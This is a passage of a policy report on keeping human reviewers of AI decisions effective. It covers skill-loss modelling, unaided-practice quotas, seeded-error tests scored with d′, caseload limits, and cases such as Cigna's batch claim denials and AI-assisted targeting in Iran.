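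During failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. Over a long run of good and bad periods, however, it misses fewer, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent, so the model does not support buying a worse tool.

All these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from any workplace. The main assumptions are:

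- Skill, basic evidence and the checker provide independent information, so they don't share the same blind spots.
- Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period without upkeep, and new training takes effect in the next period. The model doesn't say how long a period is.
- The checker is down 20 percent of the time on average, in long spells, and contributes nothing while it is down.
- Everyone knows when the checker has failed.
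- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and nobody times them to coincide with a failure.
- Staff use the checker's evidence properly, without automation bias.

The model assumes that everyone knows about the failure, so it is of limited use for the Nevada referee, who gets no warning that a draft omits the doctor's letter. The first assumption also matters, because some tools make expertise more valuable by requiring an expert to interpret their output. With those tools, the incentive to neglect skill might disappear.

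### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that plans to retrain its staff once the checker fails still needs them to start with enough skill to last until the training takes effect. If no other training is already under way, Gan and Gan give the required starting level as:

Starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. In their example, staff need a skill level of 1, keep 90 percent of their skill each period and must wait four periods for new training to help. Staff who start at 1 have enough skill for the first decision, but fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, about 37 percent more than the task demands.

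The required starting level depends heavily on the rate of skill loss. At the 15 percent loss used in the simulation, the same wait would require a starting level of about 1.63. People could start lower if handling cases by hand during the failure keeps their skills up. No one has measured these rates for radiologists reading scans without AI or for loan officers. A regulator can therefore use the formula to decide what deployers should measure, but can't yet use it to set a specific minimum.

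### The price of a minimum standard

A regulator could require every organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors if its checker fails. In the simulation, the organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this standard, so the requirement adds nothing to their costs. For the organisation with the best checker, it raises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still well below the 1.203 for the organisation with the intermediate checker, so the requirement leaves most of the saving from the better checker in place.

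These costs are for an organisation that pays for all the harm its errors cause. If an organisation with the intermediate checker pays for only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill, and its detection rate when the checker fails drops from 50 to 23 percent. It would then have to pay to meet the standard, while most of the benefit went to other people. It is therefore likely to resist the rule and unlikely to meet the standard voluntarily.

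A higher standard, such as catching 90 percent of errors without the checker, would take about 3.4 times as much skill as the organisation with the intermediate checker holds. Roughly half that amount would be enough if the organisation accepted false alarms in 20 percent of good cases during the failure instead of 5 percent. A hospital that accepted this higher rate would call back many more healthy women for further tests, causing them worry and extra appointments.

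### A rule for a radiology department

Neither the aviation record nor the model shows what share of cases a radiologist should read unaided. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return to work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the errors people must be able to catch rather than on a number of hours.

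US doctors who interpret mammograms must already read 960 every two years, or 40 a month, which gives regulators a convenient starting point. A rule could require each radiologist to read 40 a month without AI. That is 10 percent of the total for someone who reads 400 a month and 40 percent for a part-time radiologist who reads 100. A flat 10 percent requirement would give the part-time radiologist only ten unaided readings a month, even though that person probably needs the practice more. The minimum should also apply to each person, because a department could meet an average by leaving all the unaided reading to a few radiologists.

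Nobody has shown that a minimum of 40 preserves unaided skill, and the FAA's advisers raised the same objection to flying quotas. The regulator should acknowledge this in the rule and revise the number once departments have a year or two of unaided test results. If radiologists who read 20 a month score as well as those who read 60, the regulator can lower the minimum.

How the department arranges the practice determines who bears the risk. Suppose it screens 20,000 women a year and switches the AI off for 2,000 of them. In the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the same gap applied, the department would find about three fewer cancers among those 2,000 women. The estimate is rough, partly because the Swedish comparison group had two readers for each scan, but a hospital couldn't dismiss a difference that large as an acceptable part of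 training.

The radiologist could instead read the scan alone, record a finding, and only then see the AI's marks and reconsider, so the patient benefits from both readings. At the 78 extra seconds per case estimated in the lung-nodule meta-analysis, 40 cases would take about 52 more minutes a month. But a radiologist who knows the AI will look next may search less carefully, so the department can't assume that 40 such readings are as good practice as 40 without AI. It could use the unaided test to check whether they are enough.

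The department should also pick the practice cases at random. When managers decide which cases are safe enough, staff can end up with little practice, as happened at the airline that confined manual flying to conditions its pilots rarely met. If radiologists practise only on clear images from low-risk patients, they will meet the quota without practising on the scans where an AI error would be hard to spot.

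### A rule for a lending team

A loan officer could practise in much the same way, by deciding from the applicant's file before seeing the credit score or the AI's recommendation. If the officer and the AI disagree, a second officer who hasn't seen either answer could decide the case. The applicant then faces little added risk, and the bank learns something about both the officer and the tool.

A bank loses the money when it lends to someone who doesn't repay, but only some interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid, even though that applicant may lose a home or a business. It therefore has good commercial reasons to keep its officers skilled at spotting bad loans, but much weaker ones for wrongful refusals. Its position resembles that of the organisation in the simulation that bears only 30 percent of the harm. A practice minimum for lending should require a good share of the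 unaided cases to be ones the tool would refuse, since the bank is least likely to arrange that practice itself. Someone other than the officer would have to select these cases, so that the officer doesn't know the tool's answer in advance.

### Practising on simulated cases

Practice on old cases puts no patient or applicant at risk, and both the reactor and airline rules accept simulators that meet certain conditions. A reactor simulator must behave like the plant and have similar controls. In aviation, how realistic the simulator must be depends on the skill. The advisers behind the FAA recommendation thought a simpler training device was adequate for some manual handling, but recommended a full flight simulator for crosswind landings.

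Even a realistic simulator can give poor practice if pilots know what is coming. A 2013 NASA study, summarised by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, tested pilots on abnormal events presented both predictably, as is common in airline training, and less predictably, as in a real flight. It found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real emergencies. Practice on an archive of 40 scans would have the same problem if everyone knew that about half contained a cancer.

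Radiology is one of the better candidates for simulation. An archived mammogram is the same image the radiologist would have seen originally, and the hospital often knows from later tests whether the patient had cancer. Reading 40 archived scans a month would take two hours, at three minutes each. Colonoscopy is harder to simulate, because a doctor watching a recording can practise spotting polyps but not moving the instrument to bring them into view.

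Lending archives have a different gap, because a bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid but usually doesn't know whether those it refused would have. Officers who practise on loans with known outcomes will mostly learn to recognise bad approvals. For refusals, the bank would need experienced officers to agree on the right answer, and their judgment may reflect the same prejudices as the original decisions.

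### When a second checker or a suspension costs less

Gan and Gan point out that a deployer may need few or no skilled staff in reserve to cope with a failure if another checker is available, the decision can safely wait, or outside experts can help in time.

In their model, a second checker's contribution is subtracted from the skill that staff need. Without a second checker, staff need a skill level of 8.31 to catch 90 percent of errors. A backup as good as the intermediate checker, which contributes 6.25, would reduce this to 2.06. The reduction holds only if the backup keeps running when the main tool goes down and doesn't make the same mistakes. Two products that run on the same cloud service or were trained on the same hospital's scans might fail together.

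Suspending the service while the AI tool is down can be even less burdensome. A bank whose 20 loan officers each practise for two hours a month uses 480 hours a year on practice. If its tool is down for two days a year and the team handles 200 applications a day, a suspension would delay 400 applications. A two-day wait does little harm for most car loans, and the bank could keep two or three officers in practice for home buyers facing a deadline. A hospital can also postpone reading routine screening mammograms, but not the brain scan of a patient who may be having a stroke.

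The length of a failure matters as well as how often the tool is down. A provider that promises 99 percent availability could have a brief fault every day or one failure a year lasting more than three and a half days. Waiting is easy to defend during a brief fault, but harder by the third day of a long failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the benefit of a first unit of skill during a failure rises from 2.46 to 4.38 when failures are long instead of scattered, even though the checker is down for the same share of the time.

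Suspension helps only when someone knows there is a problem. The Nevada tool would have been running normally when it left out the doctor's letter, so nobody would have had a reason to suspend it. Even where suspension would be a good response to an outage, a regulator who wants reviewers to catch errors during ordinary use has a reason to require practice.

### The ethics of withholding a better tool

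Switching off a tool that improves care exposes some patients to extra risk so that doctors are better prepared to help others. The three women in the radiology example, whose cancers the department would have found with AI, would get nothing in return and would probably never learn what had happened.

Hospitals already accept something similar when they let junior doctors learn on real patients, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. Patients who receive good care today benefit from the practice doctors got on earlier patients, so it seems fair to ask them to contribute too. But a junior doctor normally has a supervisor who can correct a mistake before it harms anyone. The comparison therefore supports having the AI check the radiologist's reading afterwards more than it supports leaving the AI off altogether.

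Withholding the AI tool from live cases is easiest to justify when no safer method maintains doctors' unaided skill. If radiologists can maintain theirs by practising on archived scans or by reading each scan before they see the AI's marks, a hospital has no good reason to withhold the tool. Nobody has yet run a trial that would settle whether these methods work. The choice is harder for colonoscopy, because an AI check afterwards could review only what the doctor's camera had already shown, and a second examination would put the patient through the procedure again.

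If a hospital withholds the tool, it should spread the risk fairly. A rule that allowed "AI-free days" could lead a hospital group to hold them all at its poorest clinic, where patients are less likely to complain. Random selection across all sites would prevent this. Patients should also know that the tool may be withheld and be able to refuse, although better-informed patients will refuse more often and leave the rest with a larger share of the risk.

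The case for withholding the AI also gets weaker as the AI improves. Patients then lose more when doctors work without it, and doctors may be less likely to be right when they disagree with it. Some unaided skill could still be worth keeping for when the AI fails, or for the kinds of error that doctors remain good at catching. But if unaided radiologists would miss most of what the AI finds and rarely notice what it misses, making patients go without it so that radiologists can practise would be very hard to defend.

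## Testing reviewers with known errors

Reading 40 scans a month without AI keeps a radiologist in practice, but the count doesn't show how many cancers they miss. A regulator can measure this directly by testing reviewers on cases with known answers, including some with planted errors. Airports, cervical screening laboratories and Britain's breast screening programme have tested their staff this way for years.

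### False threat images at airports

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their ordinary work gives little sign of whether they would recognise one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. A message also appears if the screener misses an inserted item.

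The EU's aviation security rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) forbid any hint that a test image is coming. When airports use these images for on-the-job training, the library must hold at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. The rules require every X-ray screener to be evaluated every six months and told the result. Screeners also take a standard image test when they first qualify and at least every three years afterwards. Anyone who doesn't complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses the right to do the job.

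U.S. airport security directors must check the scores every month and send anyone below a target for retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The government keeps the target secret. In 2013, it received no scores from nearly 14 percent of airports, partly because airports had switched off the test software on some new X-ray machines, where it didn't work.

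In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how far an airport can trust the scores. They analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport, where the software added a fictional threat to 2.9 percent of bags. They first estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in performance. The rest is chance, because some screeners happen to get easier images.

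On average, a screener had to see 125 test images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last six months of the study, no screener saw enough images to reach 0.9. Average scores had risen by then, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones.

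The researchers also compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79 percent of the time. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's test-image score raised the odds of finding the item by almost half, enough to take a screener from finding 79 percent of items to about 85 percent. However, screeners caught a larger share of the test images than of the real items, so the scores are better for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will find.

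The study has no figures for false alarms, so a screener who rejected nearly every bag would have had an excellent score. The airport's system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected when no test image was present, and many of those bags had ordinary problems, such as a bottle over the size limit.

### The annual test for people who read cervical smears

In the United States, everyone who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer must take a test each year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), they have two hours to examine ten glass slides and must score at least 90 percent to pass. Those who fail take a second ten-slide test. If they fail again, the laboratory must retrain them and have a colleague re-examine their new slides until they pass a third, four-hour test with 20 slides. Anyone who fails the third test must stop examining smears and complete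 at least 35 hours of further education. The test is still compulsory, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that regulates these laboratories.

In 2005, 9 percent of the 12,831 people who took the cytology proficiency test failed at the first attempt. CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results* shows that this failure rate fell to 3 percent by 2008 and stayed there until 2012. In 2025, 97 percent of 8,535 people passed, according to CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

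The weakest group has been pathologists who work without a cytotechnologist, a specialist who examines the slides first. A third of them failed in 2005 and 16 percent in 2025. Their number fell by 61 percent, from 468 to 183, while the total number of people tested fell by about a third. *Pap proficiency testing*, an article in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, suggests that the test discouraged this group from practising. It also notes that no solid evidence shows the test improves patient care. The higher pass rate could mean that people became more skilled, prepared better for the test or gave up the work. Even in the last case, patients may benefit if someone better is available to read their slides.

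Ten slides are too few to judge one person accurately. If each slide is scored only as right or wrong, a reader who is right 80 percent of the time, well below the standard, has a 38 percent chance of passing the first test and a 69 percent chance of passing at least one of the three. A reader who is right 90 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of failing the first test.

The early results also suggest that luck mattered. In the *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, 33 percent of pathologists working without a cytotechnologist failed the first test, and 34 percent of those who then took the second test failed it. If the first test had picked out the weakest readers, a noticeably larger share should have failed the second. Some of them probably studied in between, but that is unlikely to fully explain the result.

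### Britain's PERFORMS scheme

PERFORMS tests people who read mammograms for the National Health Service's breast screening programme. Usually twice a year, readers receive a set of 60 difficult cases for which the organisers already know who had cancer. They mark anything suspicious and decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. The scheme compares readers with one another rather than with a fixed pass mark, and those who fall far below the rest can get extra training. Readers find out which cancers they missed and which healthy women they would have recalled, so they can't improve their results just by recalling everyone.

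In a 2023 study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, 552 readers caught an average of 90 percent of the cancers in two PERFORMS sets and correctly cleared 76 percent of the breasts without cancer. On the same sets, an AI system at its developer's recommended setting caught 84 percent and correctly cleared 89 percent. The study shows that a regulator can score reviewers and an AI system on the same cases, though the scores don't show how either would do in a clinic, where most cases are easier.

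### How to score a reviewer

Gan and Gan describe a method that would suit many kinds of review. For the Nevada referees, it could work as follows:

1. The regulator chooses the error that referees must be able to catch, such as a draft that wrongly refuses benefits because it ignores a document in the file.
2. The agency assembles files that the referees haven't seen, each with a draft refusing benefits. Independent experts establish which refusals are wrong. If there aren't enough real errors, the agency plants some.
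3. The referees decide the cases in the time they would normally have.
4. The tester works out the hit rate, which is the share of wrong refusals that the referees reject, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct refusals that they reject.
5. The tester combines the two rates into a sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime".
6. The referees decide a comparable set of cases from the file alone, with no AI draft.

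The formula for the index is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 1.282 for 90 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. Referees who reject half of the wrong refusals and 5 percent of the correct ones therefore have a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If they rejected 90 percent of the wrong refusals with the same false-alarm rate, they would score about 2.93. Someone who rejected cases at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates and score 0.

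The index, d′, separates skill from caution. If reviewers become more suspicious and reject more of everything, their hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise, and d′ stays roughly the same. It goes up only if they get better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. The index relies on a simplified model of how people judge cases, which testers can check against the results. A regulator should still look at the two rates separately, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall don't do equal harm.

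Planting errors saves a great deal of work. If 2 percent of drafts were wrong, experts would have to check 5,000 of them to find 100 errors.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 wrong drafts and 100 correct ones, a d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.16 to 2.13. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that range corresponds to catching between 31 and 69 percent of errors. A test of this size can show that referees catch far fewer than 90 percent of errors, but it can't show that they have become slightly worse since last year.

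Adding correct drafts reduces the standard error more than adding wrong ones. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct drafts, because reviewers reject only a few of them. A second hundred wrong drafts would reduce the standard error only to 0.23, while a second hundred correct drafts would reduce it to about 0.20. With 400 correct drafts, it falls to 0.16. Correct drafts are also easier to add, because most agencies have many more correct decisions than verified mistakes.

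Testing every referee this thoroughly would take too long. At 20 minutes per case, 500 cases would take one referee 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. If 20 referees shared the cases, each would need a little over eight hours, and the agency's combined score would be about as precise, as long as the referees were similar in ability. A test of this size would therefore be practical for auditing an agency, but not for licensing each referee. The combined score also might not reveal one very weak referee among 19 good ones.

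Image reading is quicker to test. At three minutes per scan, a radiologist could read 500 archived mammograms in 25 hours, spread over a year or two.

An agency can also plant errors in live work, as airports do. If 3 percent of cases are planted, a caseworker who handles 5,000 a year will see 150 of them, enough for a rough individual score. A referee who handles 500 appeals a year will see only 15, so the agency would have to combine the referees' results.

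### Comparing results with and without AI

A test with the AI switched on shows how well reviewers do their current job, but not why they miss errors. Suppose referees award benefits in 85 percent of deserving cases when they work from the file alone, but in only 50 percent when they also see an AI draft that wrongly refuses benefits. If their false-alarm rate stays the same, the draft is probably misleading them, since they know the law. If they get 50 percent right either way, they may not know enough law, or the cases may be too hard. The same referees should take both versions of the test, but with different files so that they can't remember the answers. Half should start with the AI on and half with it off.

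Where an AI tool checks work alongside people, the tester can also score the tool alone. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.645 without the tool and the tool has a d′ of 2.5 without them. If the two draw on independent evidence and the reviewers use the tool well, the squares of their scores add up:

1.645² + 2.5² ≈ 2.99²

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the tool alone would catch about 80 percent of errors, and the reviewers using it would catch 91 percent. If those reviewers scored only 2.5 in practice, the organisation would be paying for a review that caught no more errors than the tool did alone. Gan and Gan suggest that such a shortfall could arise because the reviewers notice the same things as the tool or because they defer to it. A tool that only passes or fails each case can also account for part of the gap, because it gives reviewers less information than a graded score would.

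Repeating the tool's own test on recent cases can also show whether the tool has become less accurate. A drop in its d′ means that it has, perhaps because the work has changed.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the AI, which takes little effort. But the override rate at any one time shows very little about reviewers' skill, and a substantial number of overrides doesn't prove that they are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether reviewers disagree with an AI agent less often over time, as a possible sign that they have stopped thinking critically. However, the rate would also fall if the AI improved.

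Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong. The table compares three reviewers who each check all of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 200) | Correct outputs rejected (of 9,800) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors, with 5% false alarms | 100 | 490 | 5.9% | 1.645 |
| Rejects outputs at random | 12 | 578 | 5.9% | 0 |
| Catches 90% of errors, with 4.2% false alarms | 180 | 410 | 5.9% | 3.01 |

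All three reviewers have an override rate of 5.9 percent in the log, but their accuracy differs. The first overrides 590 outputs and is right in only 100 cases, about one in six. The second does no better than chance, and the third is very good.

When errors are rare, most overrides are of correct outputs because there are so many more of them, so the override rate mainly reflects how readily a reviewer rejects outputs. A manager who noticed that the AI was wrong 2 percent of the time might tell all three reviewers to override less. The third reviewer would probably then let more real errors through.

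An organisation could learn more by having experts recheck a sample of the overrides, which would expose the second reviewer. The experts would also need to recheck a sample of the accepted outputs, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed. Only about one in 94 of the first reviewer's accepted outputs is wrong, so the experts would have to check thousands to measure the misses accurately. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the tester already knows where they are.

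### Checklists and experiments

Regulators may still prefer to inspect paperwork. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect audits under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, whether the reviewer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and chose the right decisions to override.

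Checklists are cheap, but Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every item without having effective oversight. Experiments provide real evidence, but they require people who can design and interpret them. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often to repeat the experiments. A new version of the software or a change of staff could make last year's result irrelevant. Small businesses would find experiments especially hard to afford. However, Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

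One way they suggest combining the two is to start with a checklist and move to an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but it would miss the organisations that most need testing. The diligent Nevada referee who has forgotten the law would pass every item on the checklist, so no experiment would follow. It would be better to choose organisations for testing at random or by how much harm their mistakes could do, and use the checklist to find obvious failures, such as reviewers who have no power to reject an output.

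A seeded-error test is also less demanding than the experiments Langer and colleagues have in mind. A regulator who only wants to know whether referees catch missing documents doesn't need to find out which screen design works best. Preparing good cases is the expensive part, but several agencies with similar work could share them.

### Unrealistic cases and reviewers who recognise the test

A test measures the wrong skill if planted errors look different from real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems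 affected 65 percent of images in which software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those in which it had added one to a bag. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

Planted errors in text can have similar flaws. If someone deletes the paragraph about the doctor's letter from a good draft, a later sentence may still refer to "the medical evidence", and an alert referee will notice that something was removed. A draft in which the AI really overlooked the letter would not contain that leftover reference. Agencies should therefore reuse real mistakes where they can, and before using planted cases, ask a few experienced reviewers to try to pick them out.

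Reviewers may also remember test cases. For one kind of test image, a complete picture of a bag with a threat already inside, EU rules require systems to make it reasonably certain that a screener won't see the same image twice in 12 months. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the airport's scores rose because screeners had improved or because they remembered the images.

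Covert tests can fail for the same reason. GAO reported that when a contractor repeated such tests at 40 US airports, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognising the local testers, since some airports had struggled to find people the screeners didn't know.

Planted errors also change how people work. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, largely because they become less willing to report it. Airports add fictional threats partly to make threats less rare, but the scores then come from screeners who expect to see a threat several times in a shift. A test in which half the drafts are wrong raises expectations even more. It can give a fair idea of d′, because hits and false alarms tend to rise together when people become more suspicious, but it will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch on an ordinary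 day. To estimate that share, an agency needs to plant errors in live work at close to their natural rate.

### Disputed answers

A reviewer can reasonably object to a low score if the official answer is wrong. To guard against this, the US smear test requires at least three pathologists to agree unanimously on every slide, and a biopsy to confirm any slide showing cancer or a precancerous change. *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the slides to come from ordinary laboratories, so they are real cases, although requiring unanimous agreement filters out the most ambiguous ones.

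No test can settle whether an employer should have interviewed a particular applicant. Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. For decisions like these, a regulator can test only the parts that have a clear answer. A tester could give a recruiter an AI summary that omits an electrician's licence or counts two years of parental leave as unemployment, and see whether the recruiter notices. The recruiter's score would show whether they check the facts, but not whether they choose good candidates.

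Benefits appeals are somewhere in between. Experienced lawyers will agree that a draft cites the wrong state's law, but may disagree about whether a witness was believable. An agency could have three lawyers decide each test case separately and keep only the cases on which all three agree. The rejected cases are still useful in training, where referees can discuss them without being scored.

### Planted errors that escape

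When an airport tests screeners with a fictional gun, the gun exists only on the screen, so nothing dangerous gets through if a screener misses it. But if a referee signs a draft benefits decision containing a planted error and the system sends it out, a worker could lose income because of the test.

The safest test uses an invented claimant or a closed appeal with the personal details changed, and ensures that the system can't issue a decision or payment for it. If an agency plants an error in the draft for a live case, the software has to hold the signed decision, reveal the error and restore the original draft. The referee then has to review the case again, as an airport screener does, because the original draft may contain its own mistake. This protects the worker only if the hold never fails, and it delays the decision, so a regulator should allow tests in live cases only when invented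 or closed cases won't work.

Hospitals should be stricter still and never add a false tumour to a real patient's scan, because another doctor could open it before the test is over. They can instead put an archived scan in the radiologist's queue under a fictional name, but they also need to block any phone call, appointment or treatment that the result would normally trigger. Even this test is unsuitable for urgent work, because time spent on a fictional stroke could delay care for a real patient.

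### Surveillance and the use of scores

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results for other purposes, such as judging performance. For example, an employer could use a score meant to show that a reviewer needs rest when deciding whether to dismiss them.

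Employment and privacy law may restrict such testing. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, before introducing technology that can monitor their performance. Across the EU, a reviewer's score is personal data, so the GDPR limits what the employer can do with it. Article 22 of the GDPR could also protect reviewers if software removed them from their jobs for low scores without meaningful human involvement. A regulator that requires seeded errors should therefore specify what employers may use the results for, so that employers can follow the testing rule without breaking employment law.

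Testing can work without being secret. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew the airport was monitoring them with test images, but not which bags would contain one. An agency could likewise tell referees that it plants errors, roughly how often, and who will see the results.

Attaching high stakes to test results can also distort how people behave. Mitchell and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If referees lose their jobs for missing planted errors, they will probably reject more drafts, which will delay more correct decisions. Scoring false alarms as well reduces this incentive, and so does banning bonuses or penalties based on small score differences, which are mostly luck at these sample sizes.

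The evidence on reliability supports using group and individual results differently. The regulator could require an agency to report its combined hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′, with and without AI, while individual results go to the reviewer and a trainer. If a reviewer does badly, the agency could test them on more cases to find out whether the score was bad luck, and have a colleague check their live decisions in the meantime. It should take them off live work only if the larger test confirms the problem.

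## Limits on caseload and protection for reviewers who disagree

A referee who passes a seeded-error test can catch a missing doctor's letter in the time the test allows. On an ordinary day, the same referee may have a third of that time, or may expect a poor appraisal for rejecting too many drafts. A regulator can address the first problem by limiting caseloads and the second by protecting reviewers who disagree with the system. Neither measure is much use alone, because a referee with an hour per file will still sign if managers punish overrides, and one who is free to object won't know to do so without time to open the doctor's letter.

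### How many reviewers a deployer needs

A short calculation gives the minimum staff for a given caseload:

Reviewers needed = (cases per day × minutes per adequate review) ÷ minutes each reviewer can spend reviewing per day

Suppose an agency produces 200 AI drafts a day and a proper check takes 30 minutes, the upper end of what Nevada officials expected. The checks would take 6,000 minutes a day, so if each referee has six hours a day for reviewing, the agency needs 17 referees, before allowing for holidays and illness. If it employs five, they have an average of nine minutes per draft. If some drafts get a full check, others may get almost none. An inspector can work this out from the payroll and the case log without reading the files, and a Colorado employer that has to show its managers had adequate time could use the same records.

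The time needed for an adequate review is difficult to set, because a deployer saves money by choosing a low figure. The agency could set it by giving referees comparable sets of test cases with seeded errors, allowing 10, 20 or 30 minutes per case. If referees caught 45 percent of the errors at 10 minutes, 80 percent at 20 and 82 percent at 30, the agency could easily defend 20 minutes but not 10.

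### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX, which compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepts for it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the software picked out claims that didn't match, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. PXDX is a much simpler tool than current AI, but the doctors had the same job as a person who reviews an AI's decisions.

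At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover expensive care, according to a later ProPublica article that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues protesting that they couldn't do those cases well in four minutes. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 60 doctors full time over the two months. A claim for a routine blood test may well need less time, but even at 30 seconds each, the 300,000 claims would have required about seven doctors.

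Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have sued in California, alleging that the company doesn't give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

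ProPublica described monthly scorecards that showed Cigna's medical directors how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Day alleges that review speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna says it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors.

Judging by Cigna's own estimates, a minimum review time would probably have led the company to refuse fewer claims rather than hire more doctors. In 2014 it calculated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, proper reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so Cigna would have been better off paying the claims.

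### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from at least 120 children to at least 175 people. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its designers intended and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

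The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The military says that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson argues that they are losing the ability to cross-check what leads up to it. If one person needed an hour to check each target, 1,000 targets would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take 625. Outsiders don't know how many people actually checked targets or for how long, and analysts may have prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war.

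Accounts of what went wrong at Minab conflict:

- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- Investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the analyst's note and its systems didn't share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised.
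- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
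- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

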